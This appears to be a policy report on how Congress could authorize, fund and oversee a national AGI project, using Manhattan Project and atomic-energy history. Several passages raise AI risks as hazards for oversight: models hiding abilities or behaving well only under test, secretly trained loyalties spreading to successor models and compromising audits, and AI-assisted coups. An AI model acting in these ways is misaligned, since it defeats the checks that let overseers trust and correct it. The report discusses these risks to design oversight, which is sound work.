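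How much speed matters depends largely on what AGI would do for the country that gets it first. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on a series of RAND exercises that asked participants how the government should respond to the development of an AGI. Those who thought it gave a first-mover advantage wanted an aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual processes. Other participants defined AGI differently and thought there was more time. Chessen and Martell call the idea of AGI as a "wonder weapon" dangerous and misguided, so even supporters of a national project disagree about how much of an advantage AGI would give.

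If the premise is right, it justifies quick decisions inside the project but not leaving Congress uninformed, since requiring a report within a few days of a decision doesn't delay anything. Requiring approval in advance can cause delays, and Senate confirmation often takes months. Harris and Harris suggest sorting decisions by type. They note that some authority to launch nuclear weapons has been delegated to base commanders and similar personnel, with extra checks, so that they can respond quickly. An AGI project could likewise let a small group make narrowly defined decisions immediately and send the rest to someone with more democratic accountability.

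### Why the first law matters most

Harris and Harris accept that checks take time to develop and slow a project down, but they want them in place from the beginning because they think too much concentration of power in such a project could not be fixed afterward. A small group that controlled a highly persuasive AI might be able to talk the people meant to restrain it out of doing so.

Congress also has more leverage before the project starts, because the president needs it to fund the project and a majority can attach conditions to the money. Once the project has its money and authority, a president who dislikes a new reporting duty can veto it, and Congress needs two-thirds of both chambers to override the veto. Annual appropriations preserve some of that leverage, since the president has to request more money each year and Congress can attach new conditions each time. No-year money and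 a lending bank would remove some of those chances, which makes the terms of the first law more important.

The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows what the project would look like, so Congress could define AGI badly or require reports on risks that turn out not to matter. Congress might also be unwilling to fund the project in time. Harris and Harris think an appropriation large enough to pay for the whole project would become politically realistic only after warning signs so obvious that it was too late to build a secure one.

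A law passed in a crisis can still include safeguards, however. Aschenbrenner cites the spring of 2020, when Congress appropriated trillions of dollars within weeks, as a model of how fast the government can act. The largest law Congress passed that spring also created a special inspector general, a committee of inspectors general to track the money, and a congressional oversight commission. Its drafters could borrow from the 2008 bank rescue, which had similar bodies. Legislators who expect to write an AGI law in a hurry could prepare similar provisions now.

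The AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* proposes a select committee on AGI, which Congress could set up without a national project. This is one of the few specific policies that the forecasting group is entirely comfortable recommending. Either chamber can create a select committee by its own resolution, without the president's signature.

### What happened when a president started first

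The Genesis Mission is the closest test, although it is public, applies AI to science and is much smaller than any of the five plans. The order that created it, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), requires the energy secretary to report to the president every year on the mission's progress, partnerships and needs. It does not require a report to Congress, set an end date or mention an inspector general, though the Energy Department already has one.

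President Trump could start the Genesis Mission with money Congress had already approved. According to IFP's *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, most of the funding came from the Department of Energy's regular appropriations, and the 2025 budget law provided another $150 million for civilian science and $115 million for the nuclear weapons agency. Hill Heat's *Review of the Department of Energy Reorganization* (2025) identifies section 50404 of that law as congressional authorization for the mission. The section funded AI partnerships between national laboratories and companies, so Congress had approved this kind of work before the president announced the mission.

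The mission then grew. *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026) reports that its goals now include doubling the productivity of American research and quantum computing aims, and that about 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion. By October 2026, the Department of Energy was describing the awards as work on "Super Intelligence" for science in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). That may be little more than a new label, but a dedicated law would normally have stated the mission's purpose, and officials would have had to ask Congress before going well beyond it.

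The *GENESIS Act* (BillTrack50, 2025), a bill from December 2025, would give the order the force of law. A later president could then no longer cancel the mission by executive order alone, but the annual report would still go only to the president unless Congress added its own terms.

Congress has had more effect through the budget. The White House asked for $1.2 billion for a new AI and quantum office at the Energy Department, which would have supported the Genesis Mission, and both chambers refused. The Senate's draft bill instead allows up to about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three existing offices. Darío Gil, who directs the mission, has also had to rebut reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*).

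Gil told Wilkinson that he had no bigger priority than Congress and that the mission could not reach its intended scale "without Congress making it their own". He gives demonstrations to members of both parties and offers their committees technical help, which no law requires, because he needs their votes for next year's money. The director of an AGI project with private investors, a lending bank and a large no-year reserve would need those votes much less.

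## What do plans written to make such a project safer add?

Writers who worry about a national AGI project have thought harder than its advocates about who could stop it. Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to reduce the risks if the government centralizes AGI development, but takes no position on whether it should. Her blueprint is the only one that centers on a body with legal power to refuse the project's next step. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, is about the danger that a few people could use such systems to seize power. Barnett and Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would prefer that the project never start.

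### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to pass a law giving a board of technical experts the power to approve or block the project's riskiest decisions. The main ones are whether to train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether to use a finished model inside the project for particular kinds of research. Civilians would lead the board, and its members would have the same access to data centers, information and staff as on-site contractors.

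Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing members roughly as the government chooses those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, no more than three of them from one party, and the Senate confirms them. But that board can only make recommendations, which the department must answer and may reject. She wants binding decisions, so she names the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose five commissioners set binding rules for reactors, as perhaps the closest match.

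The board would vote before and after each model's main training run, before anyone uses the model inside the project, and before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power. For each vote, the technical team would have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe. The project could go ahead only if a supermajority agreed, though a simple majority could be enough for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new way of testing models.

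Hastings-Woodhouse does not say how large the supermajority should be. If Congress chose two-thirds of a five-member board, four members would have to agree, so two members could block a training run and no party could approve one alone. The wording would matter most when seats were empty. With two vacancies, two votes could approve a training run if the rule counted only sitting members, but the board could not approve any run if the rule counted all five seats.

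These rules would probably stop the project at some point. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the project should follow them strictly, but that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025. She concludes that the project will probably need pauses and should prepare for them. A president who started the project to win a race would find pauses hard to accept.

### Reports that stop at the project's leaders

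None of the five plans by advocates sets a timetable for reports. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams report at regular intervals, perhaps every quarter. They would also report whenever the project increased its "effective compute" by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list drawn up in advance.

Effective compute is the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. Hastings-Woodhouse found that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If a project had to report at those intervals and increased its effective compute 64-fold in a year, it would file six, three or two reports, respectively. The regular reports would cover slow periods, and the list of capabilities would trigger a report if a model suddenly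 learned something dangerous between the others.

She wants the project to report a capability well before it becomes dangerous enough to require a pause, so that there is time to act. Early reporting depends on good tests, but she found that none of the existing company frameworks or government rules defined both the capabilities and the tests precisely enough. She therefore recommends very cautious thresholds until researchers produce better ones.

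The plan lists the board, chosen officials in the executive branch, and the project's own audit and risk monitoring teams as recipients of the reports, but not Congress. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse would model reporting on CRITIC, a system that has carried urgent national security warnings to the president and other senior officials since 1959. CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one in its first year. The State Department now practices delivering such messages in under ten minutes.

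A system that sends one message to many people at once could easily include a few congressional leaders without slowing the warning to the president. Congress could require this in the law that creates the board.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a formal dissent channel for staff who disagree with a decision. She considers the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process the best example. There, a panel of three reviews a technical objection, ideally with nobody from the objector's chain of command. A representative could argue the case to keep the objector anonymous. She also asks for stronger whistleblower protection, which would require new legislation. Current law protects contractors who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, but such a danger is hard to prove when experts disagree about how likely an AI disaster is. One option she cites would protect anyone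 who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely.

### An inspector general who tests the safety methods

Hastings-Woodhouse expects existing auditors to cover part of the project. If it were a defense contract, the Pentagon's inspector general, who reports findings to Congress twice a year, could examine it. GAO could track the spending and assess how well the government worked with its contractors, as it did in 2021 for Operation Warp Speed, the Covid-19 vaccine program.

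She doubts that either office has enough technical knowledge to test whether the project's safety methods work. She therefore recommends a specialized audit team, which she suggests could be a special inspector general like those Congress created for Afghanistan's reconstruction and the 2008 bank rescue. Unusually for an inspector general, the team would look for ways the safety methods could fail, such as a model that behaves well only because it has detected that it is being tested.

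A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. Hastings-Woodhouse wants different people to estimate the risks and to manage them, because a manager under pressure to beat China could be tempted to see less risk. A 1983 National Research Council report on risk assessment in the federal government recommended a clear distinction between the two tasks but advised against separating the staff completely, since they might stop talking to each other.

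Hastings-Woodhouse presents the special inspector general as a form of internal audit, but the office would also be the blueprint's main regular way for Congress to learn bad news about the project. An ordinary internal team with the same skills would satisfy her recommendation too, but it would report only to the project.

### When the president wants to continue

Her blueprint would let any member of the technical staff halt a training run by telling a designated colleague. The staff member might have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour. If those teams found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official within several more hours, and the board would decide whether to resume. The president could also order a halt at any time.

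The president's power to halt the project is useful only when the president wants to stop. Suppose tests suggest a new model may be hiding some of its abilities. The board votes 3–2 to use the model for research anyway, but approval requires four votes. The president believes China is three months behind and wants to continue.

The president could try dismissing the two dissenters. Hastings-Woodhouse does not discuss the removal of board members, but President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, her closest model for the board, in June 2025. Since 2020 the Supreme Court has also narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from dismissal. If the voting rule counted only sitting members, the remaining three could then approve the AI model. If it counted all five seats, the president would have to wait for the Senate to confirm at least one replacement.

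If most members of Congress agreed with the dissenters, they could pass a law to stop the work, but the president could veto it. If every member voted, 34 senators or 146 representatives could sustain the veto. Congress could avoid this problem by using the first law to bar spending on any model above a certain level until Congress approved it by a new law. The president would then need majorities in both chambers to continue, and the project would stay paused while they debated.

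Congress could not replace the staff's power to halt a training run, because it cannot act within an hour. But an emergency halt lasts only until the people in charge lift it. If Congress wants a pause to continue against the president's wishes, it has to arrange that in advance.

Hastings-Woodhouse's plan includes no sunset clause and no vote by which Congress could end the project, but she wants the project's leaders to remain willing to abandon the race if they find compelling evidence that they cannot build AGI safely. She would have a separate body track China's progress for them, because the people building AGI would have a reason to exaggerate it.

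Barnett and Scher emphasize a change of course even more. They rate the risks of war, of losing control of AI and of locking in a bad political order as high under a US national project, and only the risk of misuse as low. If the government started one anyway, they would want it to recognize the danger and switch to halting advanced AI worldwide. They list who should make that decision and how to make the project publicly accountable as open questions, and note that the people in power might have to give up that power.

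They also mention that bureaucracy, civilian advisers and public input might make the project less of a race. The advocates mostly see the resulting delays as a drawback. Congressional approval would also cause delay, and whether that is a drawback depends on whether China or the AI itself is the greater danger.

A worldwide halt would require ways to check that other countries had stopped. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes developing these at an Energy Department laboratory, outside the core project and under lighter security. Congress could question the laboratory work's managers in public and fund the work separately, so that it could continue even if Congress cut the main project's budget.

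### Who watches the people in charge?

Hastings-Woodhouse treats the concentration of power as outside the scope of her blueprint, although she lists an attempted coup by insiders among the crises to plan for. Forethought's researchers start from that danger. Coups have always needed willing soldiers and officials, but the researchers fear that a leader could replace those people with obedient AI systems, or secretly train a model to be loyal to one person and have it build the same loyalty into its successors.

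They think a single project would make hidden loyalties in AI systems harder to detect. When several companies have similar models, they can use their own systems to monitor one another's. A project far ahead of everyone else would know much more than outsiders about how to hide a loyalty and how to find one. Its internal audits would also be unreliable, because the AI systems helping with them might share the hidden loyalty.

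An inspector general could read every document in the project and still miss what someone had trained a model to do. Forethought recommends giving auditors access to the models' internals and training data, and ideally to the training code and its change history. Congress could give an inspector general a legal right to this access, but the office would still need staff who could understand the material.

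Forethought gives legislatures more to do than any other blueprint does. Its researchers want developers to share five kinds of information with legislators from all major parties:

- what the AI systems can do
- who uses them, for what, and with how much computing power
- the rules that the developers trained them to follow
- the safeguards against a coup
- the developers' own assessment of the risk

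Forethought also proposes building technical expertise within the legislature. If the government withheld a powerful AI system for strategy or persuasion from the public, it would give trusted outsiders, including legislators from several parties, the same access to it as the head of state. Congressional staff could then ask the AI system advising the president their own questions instead of relying on a briefing about it.

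For a single centralized project, Forethought wants oversight by legislative committees and courts, and ideally by allied countries. In a footnote, it suggests that the legislature might have to approve the hiring and firing of the project's top officials, and perhaps its most consequential decisions. But the Supreme Court ruled in *Myers v. United States* (1926) that Congress could not require the Senate's consent before the president removed an official. Congress could more safely require its approval by law before the project spent money on particular models.

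Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) suggests restricting a centralized project's right to earn money, buy advertising, invest in media companies or lobby. A project that could not fund itself would have to keep asking Congress for money. The private investors in Harris and Harris's plan would make the project less dependent on Congress.

In the same note, Forethought asks what would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it became very powerful. This is the hardest objection to every safeguard discussed here, and Forethought answers it only in part. A leader acting alone could not remove some safeguards, such as the terms on which a company sells AI to the government. Some leaders might also try to seize power only if it were easy, so even an imperfect barrier could deter them. Because of these risks, Forethought would avoid a centralized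 project unless it was necessary to reduce other dangers.

### An arrangement that has to be renegotiated

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that extremely fast AI progress would give the first project to build AGI so large an advantage that it became, in effect, a world government. Forethought argues that this possibility, if real, is a reason to prefer a project run by several democracies under temporary rules, with a binding agreement to renegotiate them after a certain number of years. People should be able to write better rules later, when they understand AGI and can use it to help them.

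Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a work-in-progress note, includes a draft treaty for such a project. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, which determines votes, and the other founding members would hold 15 percent. The other suggested founders are Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. Permanent rules would replace temporary ones within five years of AGI's development or in 2045, whichever came first.

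This plan comes closer to a sunset clause than any other blueprint, but its deadline is weak. The draft does not close the project if the members fail to agree on permanent rules. The five years also begin only once AGI exists, when the project might already be too powerful for anyone to make it comply. The plan is modeled on Intelsat, an international satellite organization that began under temporary rules in 1964. Its members hoped to have permanent rules in force by 1970, but these took effect only in 1973.

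The plan would also give the leaders of every founding country access to kill switches for the project's data centers, half of which would be in the United States. The prime minister of New Zealand, for example, could shut down American data centers against the president's wishes, while Congress would have no switch. The draft treaty gives national legislatures no role, although the United States could not pay its share without an appropriation.

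### Nine blueprints against the five questions

None of the nine blueprints includes a sunset for the project or a termination vote in Congress. Only Hastings-Woodhouse gives an inspector general a role. She relies on inspectors general's existing legal access to records and does not explain how that access would work in a special access program. The table has no row for Barnett and Scher because they ask how a national project should work without proposing an organization for it.

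In the table, "specified" means that the blueprint names a particular body, rule or date. "Mentioned" means that it raises the question without giving that detail. "Absent" means that it doesn't raise the question, which does not imply opposition.

| Blueprint | Who authorizes it? | How long does the money last? | What must it report? | What ends it? | Who inspects it from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
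| USCC | Specified: Congress | Mentioned: multiyear contracting, no period | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Special Competitive Studies Project | Absent | Mentioned: "funding vehicles" and a bank | Absent | Absent for the project | Absent |
| Chessen and Martell | Absent | Absent | Mentioned: a public program | Absent | Absent |
| Laye | Absent | Mentioned: government funding, no period | Mentioned: public disclosures | Absent | Absent |
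| Aschenbrenner | Mentioned: Congress "likely" involved | Mentioned: trillions, no period | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Harris and Harris | Mentioned: Congress must accept major funding | Specified: no-year money | Mentioned: staff must report problems | Mentioned: a halt if safeguards fail | Mentioned: an oversight team, employer not stated |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Mentioned: an act of Congress for the board only | Absent | Specified: three triggers, but no reports to Congress | Mentioned: the board or president can halt work | Specified: inspectors general and GAO |
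| Forethought, on coups | Absent | Mentioned: oversight as a condition of funding | Specified: five kinds of information for legislators, no timetable | Mentioned: legislature might approve major decisions | Specified: legislative committees, courts and independent auditors |
| Forethought, international project | Specified: a treaty | Mentioned: members invest in stages | Absent | Specified for the temporary rules only | Absent |

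## How did Congress oversee the Manhattan Project?

The Commission wanted Congress to establish a program like the Manhattan Project, but President Franklin Roosevelt began the original on his own authority. Almost none of the members of Congress who voted to fund it knew they were paying for a bomb. Congress did not pass a law for the atomic program until 1946, a year after the war. That law created a congressional committee with arguably more power over a secret program than any committee has today. An author who cites the Manhattan Project as a model could mean the wartime program, the program under the 1946 law, or just the size and speed of the effort, and the proposals rarely specify which.

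### Where the money came from

In under four years, the project grew from a purchase of laboratory supplies into a construction program across several states. The final total and most of the early figures below come from Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* (the web edition of an Energy Department history) and Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (the government's account from August 1945).

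| Date | Amount | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| February 1940 | $6,000 | First federal payment, for graphite and uranium experiments |
| December 1941 | $4–5 million | Estimate for the next stage by Vannevar Bush, who ran wartime research for Roosevelt |
| December 1941 | $400,000 | Award to the physicist Ernest Lawrence for one method of separating uranium |
| June 1942 | About $90 million | Proposed budget for fiscal 1943 |
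| December 1942 | $500 million | Costs itemized in the plan for full-scale plants that Roosevelt approved |
| 1944 | $800 million | New money in the Army's spending bill |
| February 1945 | $1.2 billion | Spending to date, as officials reported it to a House subcommittee |
| End of the war | $2.2 billion | Approximate total spending |

These amounts include payments, estimates and approvals, so they do not add up to the total, which some accounts put slightly below $2 billion. More than 90 percent of the money paid for factories and for producing uranium and plutonium.

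Roosevelt said in October 1941 that he would find the money for the project, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, FDR approves funding the Manhattan Project*. That was easy while the project needed only a few million dollars. In 1942 the project passed to the Army Corps of Engineers, which, as Atomic Archive explains, offered military secrecy and experience with large construction projects. The Corps also had large appropriations for wartime construction, so one more set of factories would not stand out in its budget.

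Robert Patterson, the under secretary of war, told Secretary of War Henry Stimson in February 1945 that the project's money came from Corps of Engineers appropriations and from an account Patterson supervised called "Expediting Production" (*Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, 1945). The Times reporter Catie Edmondson, interviewed in Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, says that officials at first drew on money Congress had already approved under other headings. By 1944 they feared that Germany was moving faster and wanted more than they could take from existing accounts, so they asked for $800 million under "expediting production".

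An agency may use an appropriation only for the purpose Congress specified, but the wording of this appropriation was broad enough to cover a plutonium plant. The words of a spending bill are law even if most members misunderstand them. The secrecy therefore did not necessarily make the spending unlawful, but it did deprive members of a chance to decide whether the bomb was worth the money. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who questioned the item.

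### Who knew, and when

Senator Harry Truman led a special Senate committee that investigated waste in war production and could subpoena witnesses, as a former congressional investigator recalls in the Truman Library's *Oral History Interview*. When Truman asked about a suspicious plant in 1943, Stimson telephoned him and said it was part of an important secret project. Truman agreed not to pursue the matter. He learned what the plant was for only after he became president in April 1945.

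Truman deferred to Stimson because he trusted him and the country was at war. The law had little to do with his decision, since his committee could have tried to compel testimony. The committee did not always defer so easily. Patterson recalled that it had once decided to visit the plutonium works near Pasco, Washington, and that the War Department had refused.

In February 1944, Stimson, Bush and General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff, told House Speaker Sam Rayburn, Majority Leader John McCormack and Minority Leader Joseph Martin about the bomb. In June, Stimson and Bush told Senators Alben Barkley, Wallace White, Elmer Thomas and Styles Bridges. Marshall could not attend the Senate meeting, which disappointed Stimson because Marshall had so impressed the House leaders.

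Other members knew there was an expensive secret project but not what it was. Patterson and Marshall had told the House subcommittee on military appropriations, in closed sessions and off the record, that some of the Army's large requests were for an important project. The project employed 120,000 people by Patterson's count, so members also heard about it from constituents, including rumors of waste and expensive housing. Patterson warned Stimson that members were growing restless because they could learn nothing officially.

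The most persistent of them was Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on that subcommittee who paid for his own trips to inspect military sites. In early 1944 Patterson persuaded him to drop a planned visit to the project. A year later the War Department ran short of "Expediting Production" money and asked another House subcommittee to let it transfer funds from other accounts. Officials told the members that $1.2 billion had already gone into the project and declined to answer several of their questions. The subcommittee raised no objection, but Engel was very angry that the department had refused to give him any details.

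On February 24, 1945, Patterson and General Leslie Groves, the project's director, met Engel and two friendlier Republicans, John Taber and Richard Wigglesworth. Patterson said he did not know the nature of the project himself. Engel replied that it was his duty to ask what the department was buying with public money, and threatened to demand an investigation unless he learned more.

He had leverage because the House was due to debate the subcommittee's report the following Wednesday, and the Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads, housing and industrial plant, and suggested that congressional leaders choose two senators and two representatives to visit the main sites.

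Roosevelt eventually approved a visit to the uranium works at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Truman approved it again after Roosevelt died. Engel and a few other House members went. Groves later wrote that they were so impressed that they asked whether the site needed more money, though Edmondson warns that not everything Groves said was reliable.

### What the briefed leaders could do

No law required Stimson to brief anyone in Congress. He briefed its leaders because he needed money and needed them to stop other members from asking about it. According to the National Constitution Center, the leaders told their colleagues that the spending items were part of the war effort and should not be questioned. One of the briefed members apparently told a reporter the secret, and Rayburn found the reporter and persuaded him not to publish it.

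The leaders could have refused the request, delayed the bill, asked for regular reports or complained privately to Roosevelt, but they had almost no means of judging whether they should. One senator received his invitation by telephone an hour before the meeting, with an instruction not to tell even his staff where he was going. Thomas had never heard of fission, and Rayburn did not know who Bush was. Neither man could have asked an independent expert to check what Bush said about the physics or what Groves said about the cost.

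The leaders also heard about the project late. Roosevelt had approved the full-scale plants more than a year earlier and construction was well advanced, so a refusal would have wasted much of what the Army had spent. Unlike their colleagues, the leaders could give informed consent to the project, but they could not supervise it.

Engel learned less about the bomb than the leaders did, but he did more of what is usually called oversight. He asked how much the Army had spent and on what, and kept asking until officials offered him an answer. He could ask only because the War Department had run short of money and had to return to Congress.

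### Checks inside the executive branch

A small group of officials set policy for the project: Roosevelt, Vice President Henry Wallace, Stimson, Marshall, Bush and his deputy, James Conant. A representative of the Budget Bureau, which reviewed agencies' spending plans for the president, attended the group's meeting in December 1941. According to Atomic Archive, Bush made the final decisions on recommendations for construction contracts.

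From September 1942 a Military Policy Committee supervised Groves more closely. Stimson had proposed seven or nine members, but Groves successfully argued for three, because he could keep three people well informed. The small committee made decisions quickly, but Bush chaired it with Conant as his alternate, so two of the project's main supporters were also its main supervisors.

Outside engineers reviewed the technical plans, but they could only advise and could not stop the work. In late 1942 a committee under Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at MIT, compared the competing ways of making bomb material. Bush's report to Roosevelt that December accepted most of the committee's advice but proposed skipping a pilot plant for the plutonium reactor, according to Atomic Archive.

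Auditors were responsible for controlling contract costs. Many wartime contracts were "cost-plus-fixed-fee", meaning the government paid a contractor's allowable costs plus a fee agreed in advance. If a company expects to spend $100 million for a fee of $3 million and then spends $150 million, it still earns $3 million, but the government pays $153 million instead of $103 million. Because the contractor's fee stays the same whatever it spends, someone else has to check the costs. The War Department's *Administrative Audit Procedures for Cost-Plus-A-Fixed-Fee Supply Contracts* (1946) set rules for all its agencies that managed such supply contracts, under a policy dating from May 1942. The rules presumably covered the Manhattan Project's supply contracts too. Auditors can use this kind of audit to find inflated invoices, but not to determine whether a factory is worth building.

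Fear of Congress also acted as a check on the project. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who coordinated the war economy, warned Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion with no certainty of a working bomb, and that failure would bring a relentless investigation. Byrnes suggested that impartial scientists review the project. Stimson responded by showing Roosevelt a list of the eminent scientists already working on it, and no outside review followed.

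### When the German threat disappeared

The United States started the project to prevent Hitler from being the only one with an atomic bomb, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010). American officials had little reliable intelligence about the German program until late in the war. ALSOS, an Allied mission that followed the armies into Europe, then found that German work had never left the laboratory and had foundered by mid-1942, according to Atomic Archive. The mission had strong evidence of this by the end of 1944.

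The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos soon afterward because he saw no further reason to build the bomb. The government continued for different reasons. In a memorandum to Stimson (1945) on April 23, two weeks before Germany surrendered, Groves described the bomb as a way to win the remaining war sooner and save American lives. He added that the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead in atomic weapons. By June 6, a committee of senior advisers had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to an account by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office.

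Those may have been good reasons, since American troops were still dying in the Pacific. But Congress never considered whether they justified the cost. When the War Department asked to transfer the money in February 1945, the subcommittee could not have asked about the German program because its members did not know the money was for a bomb. The few leaders who did know had no second briefing scheduled where Stimson would have had to explain what had changed.

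A national AGI project that begins as a race with China could outlive its justification, as the Manhattan Project did. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a separate body to track China's progress. A similar body tracking Germany would have addressed the Manhattan Project's ignorance about its rival, but it would have helped Congress only if it had to report to Congress as well as to the project's leaders.

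### The law that followed

In October 1945 Truman asked Congress to pass the May-Johnson bill, which would have given a new atomic commission sweeping powers. Groves, Bush and Conant supported it in the House, while many of the project's scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge objected, as Atomic Archive describes. They feared, among other things, that the military would keep control of peacetime research. Truman later withdrew his support, and a special Senate committee under Brien McMahon of Connecticut wrote another bill.

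Even Groves told the Senate Special Committee on Atomic Energy (1945) that an independent commission should have complete authority over the field, "subject only to the approval of Congress and the President", with broad discretion and adequate funds. He also complained that the project was losing key people every day because Congress had not settled its future.

Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946. On January 1, 1947, the Act moved the project's plants, laboratories and weapons work from the Army to the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which had five civilian members appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate. The AEC needed the president's express consent to make bombs and had to obtain it at least once a year. The Act set no expiry date for the program.

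For Congress, the most important part was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. It had nine members from each chamber, no more than five of the nine from one party, and it handled all atomic energy bills, civilian and military. The AEC had to keep it "fully and currently informed". In 1944 Stimson had chosen whom to tell, how much and when. After 1946 the AEC had a continuing legal duty to inform 18 members, who had their own staff and could recall officials when an answer was unsatisfactory. (Laws on intelligence activities later adopted similar language.)

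The Joint Committee's powers grew. At first the AEC could seek appropriations under a standing authorization, but in 1954 Congress began to require specific authorization for the agency's construction projects, and in 1963 it extended the requirement to the rest of the budget. The committee wrote those authorization bills. Some laws also let it review certain decisions before they took effect, so it could influence them. One form of this power was the legislative veto, which let Congress, a single chamber or even a committee block an executive decision without passing a law. The Supreme Court ruled such vetoes unconstitutional in 1983.

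The appropriations committees kept their own controls. In 1952 Congress gave the AEC almost $3 billion in one act, more than the whole wartime project had cost, but barred it from starting any plant without enough money to finish it. Truman (1952) urged the leaders of both chambers to remove the restriction, but they kept it. The AEC therefore had to disclose a plant's full cost before construction began, when Congress could still refuse without leaving a half-built factory. The leaders whom Stimson briefed in 1944 did not have that chance.

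### A committee that wanted more bombs

The Joint Committee was well informed, but critics charged that it had become the program's advocate. Its record on weapons strongly supports that charge. The committee pressed for more nuclear material and a larger stockpile whichever party controlled Congress, and McMahon and the staff director, William Borden, were among the most determined supporters of expansion. The committee later resisted giving the new Environmental Protection Agency authority over radiation standards.

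The committee could still be harsh toward the people running the program. In 1949 Senator Bourke Hickenlooper accused the AEC's chairman, David Lilienthal, of "incredible mismanagement". But a committee can criticize an agency's managers as careless or slow without questioning the program's size, and members who wanted more bombs had good reason to complain about delays.

The committee's structure probably encouraged this. No other committee had its access to secret information or could write atomic energy bills, so few people in Congress knew enough to contradict it. Members also stayed for a long time. Chet Holifield of California, for example, served from 1946 to December 1974. Long-serving members understood the technology better than any newcomer could, but they had also spent much of their careers building the industry they oversaw.

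During the 1960s, critics increasingly argued that the AEC's safety rules were too weak, partly because the same agency both promoted and regulated nuclear power. Congress split the AEC into separate bodies in the mid-1970s. It also gave most of the Joint Committee's civilian work to other committees, and abolished the Joint Committee in August 1977.

In 2004 the commission that investigated the September 11 attacks proposed a joint intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004) found no such provision in either the Senate's committee reforms or the intelligence bills that both chambers passed that October. Recent proposals for a joint committee on AI would have to overcome the same reluctance of existing committees to give up their authority.

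### What could happen again

Some of the secrecy depended on the war. The government had far more control over the press, and a member who asked questions risked seeming to obstruct the war effort. The bomb's cost was also easier to hide because $800 million was less than 1 percent of federal spending in a year. Harris and Harris expect a secure AGI project to cost significantly more than $300 billion a year, which would be over a quarter of the Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2027. The government could not hide that much under a vague budget heading, although its share might be small enough to hide if private investors paid for most of the computing.

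Other features of the project's funding and oversight have become routine. Aftergood (2014), who studied government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, writes that the Manhattan Project set the pattern for later secret programs, including black budgets and minimal notice to Congress. Broad accounts also remain common. The $1 billion that Congress appropriated in 2025 for Defense Production Act purchases came with no more direction than the wartime "expediting production" account.

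People in Congress told Edmondson that nobody could keep a secret like the Manhattan Project now, because a member would leak it for publicity. She is less sure, since senior members of the national security committees tend to be discreet. The wartime record is inconclusive. Aftergood notes that the project generated more than 1,500 leak investigations, yet most of Congress did not learn about the bomb until the Army had used it.

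Congress could also repeat most of what it did after the war. It could require an AGI project to keep a committee fully informed, authorize the project's budget every year and stop it from starting a data center without the money to finish it. It could avoid some of the Joint Committee's bias by limiting how long members serve and by giving a second committee access to the same information. The only postwar tool it could no longer use is the legislative veto, though a ban on spending that lasts until Congress passes a new law would have a similar effect.

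## How were later large programs, secret and open, overseen?

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy covered only atomic matters. When the government began building spy planes and satellites in the 1950s, no committee had a comparable right to know about them, and the executive branch went back to something close to the wartime arrangement.

### Spy planes without vouchers

In late 1954 President Eisenhower approved the U-2, an aircraft that could photograph the Soviet Union from very high altitude, and gave the project to the CIA. The agency paid for it with "unvouchered" funds. Most agencies must support a payment with a voucher, a document that auditors can check against what the agency bought. Under the CIA Act of 1949, the CIA's director can replace the voucher with a certificate stating that the payment served a confidential purpose. Congress had still appropriated the money for the CIA,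 but without knowing what it would buy.

The director could spend a contingency reserve on covert work if the president and the budget director approved. According to Laurie's official history, *Congress and the National Reconnaissance Office* (2001), the CIA's Richard Bissell wrote the first check himself and mailed it in a plain envelope to the home of Kelly Johnson, who managed the project at Lockheed.

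Lockheed built 20 U-2 aircraft for about $19 million, under a contract worth $22.5 million, according to the National Security Archive. That price excluded the engines. The Air Force supplied them from its own orders because a separate contract might have exposed the project, so part of the U-2's cost was hidden in the Air Force's budget.

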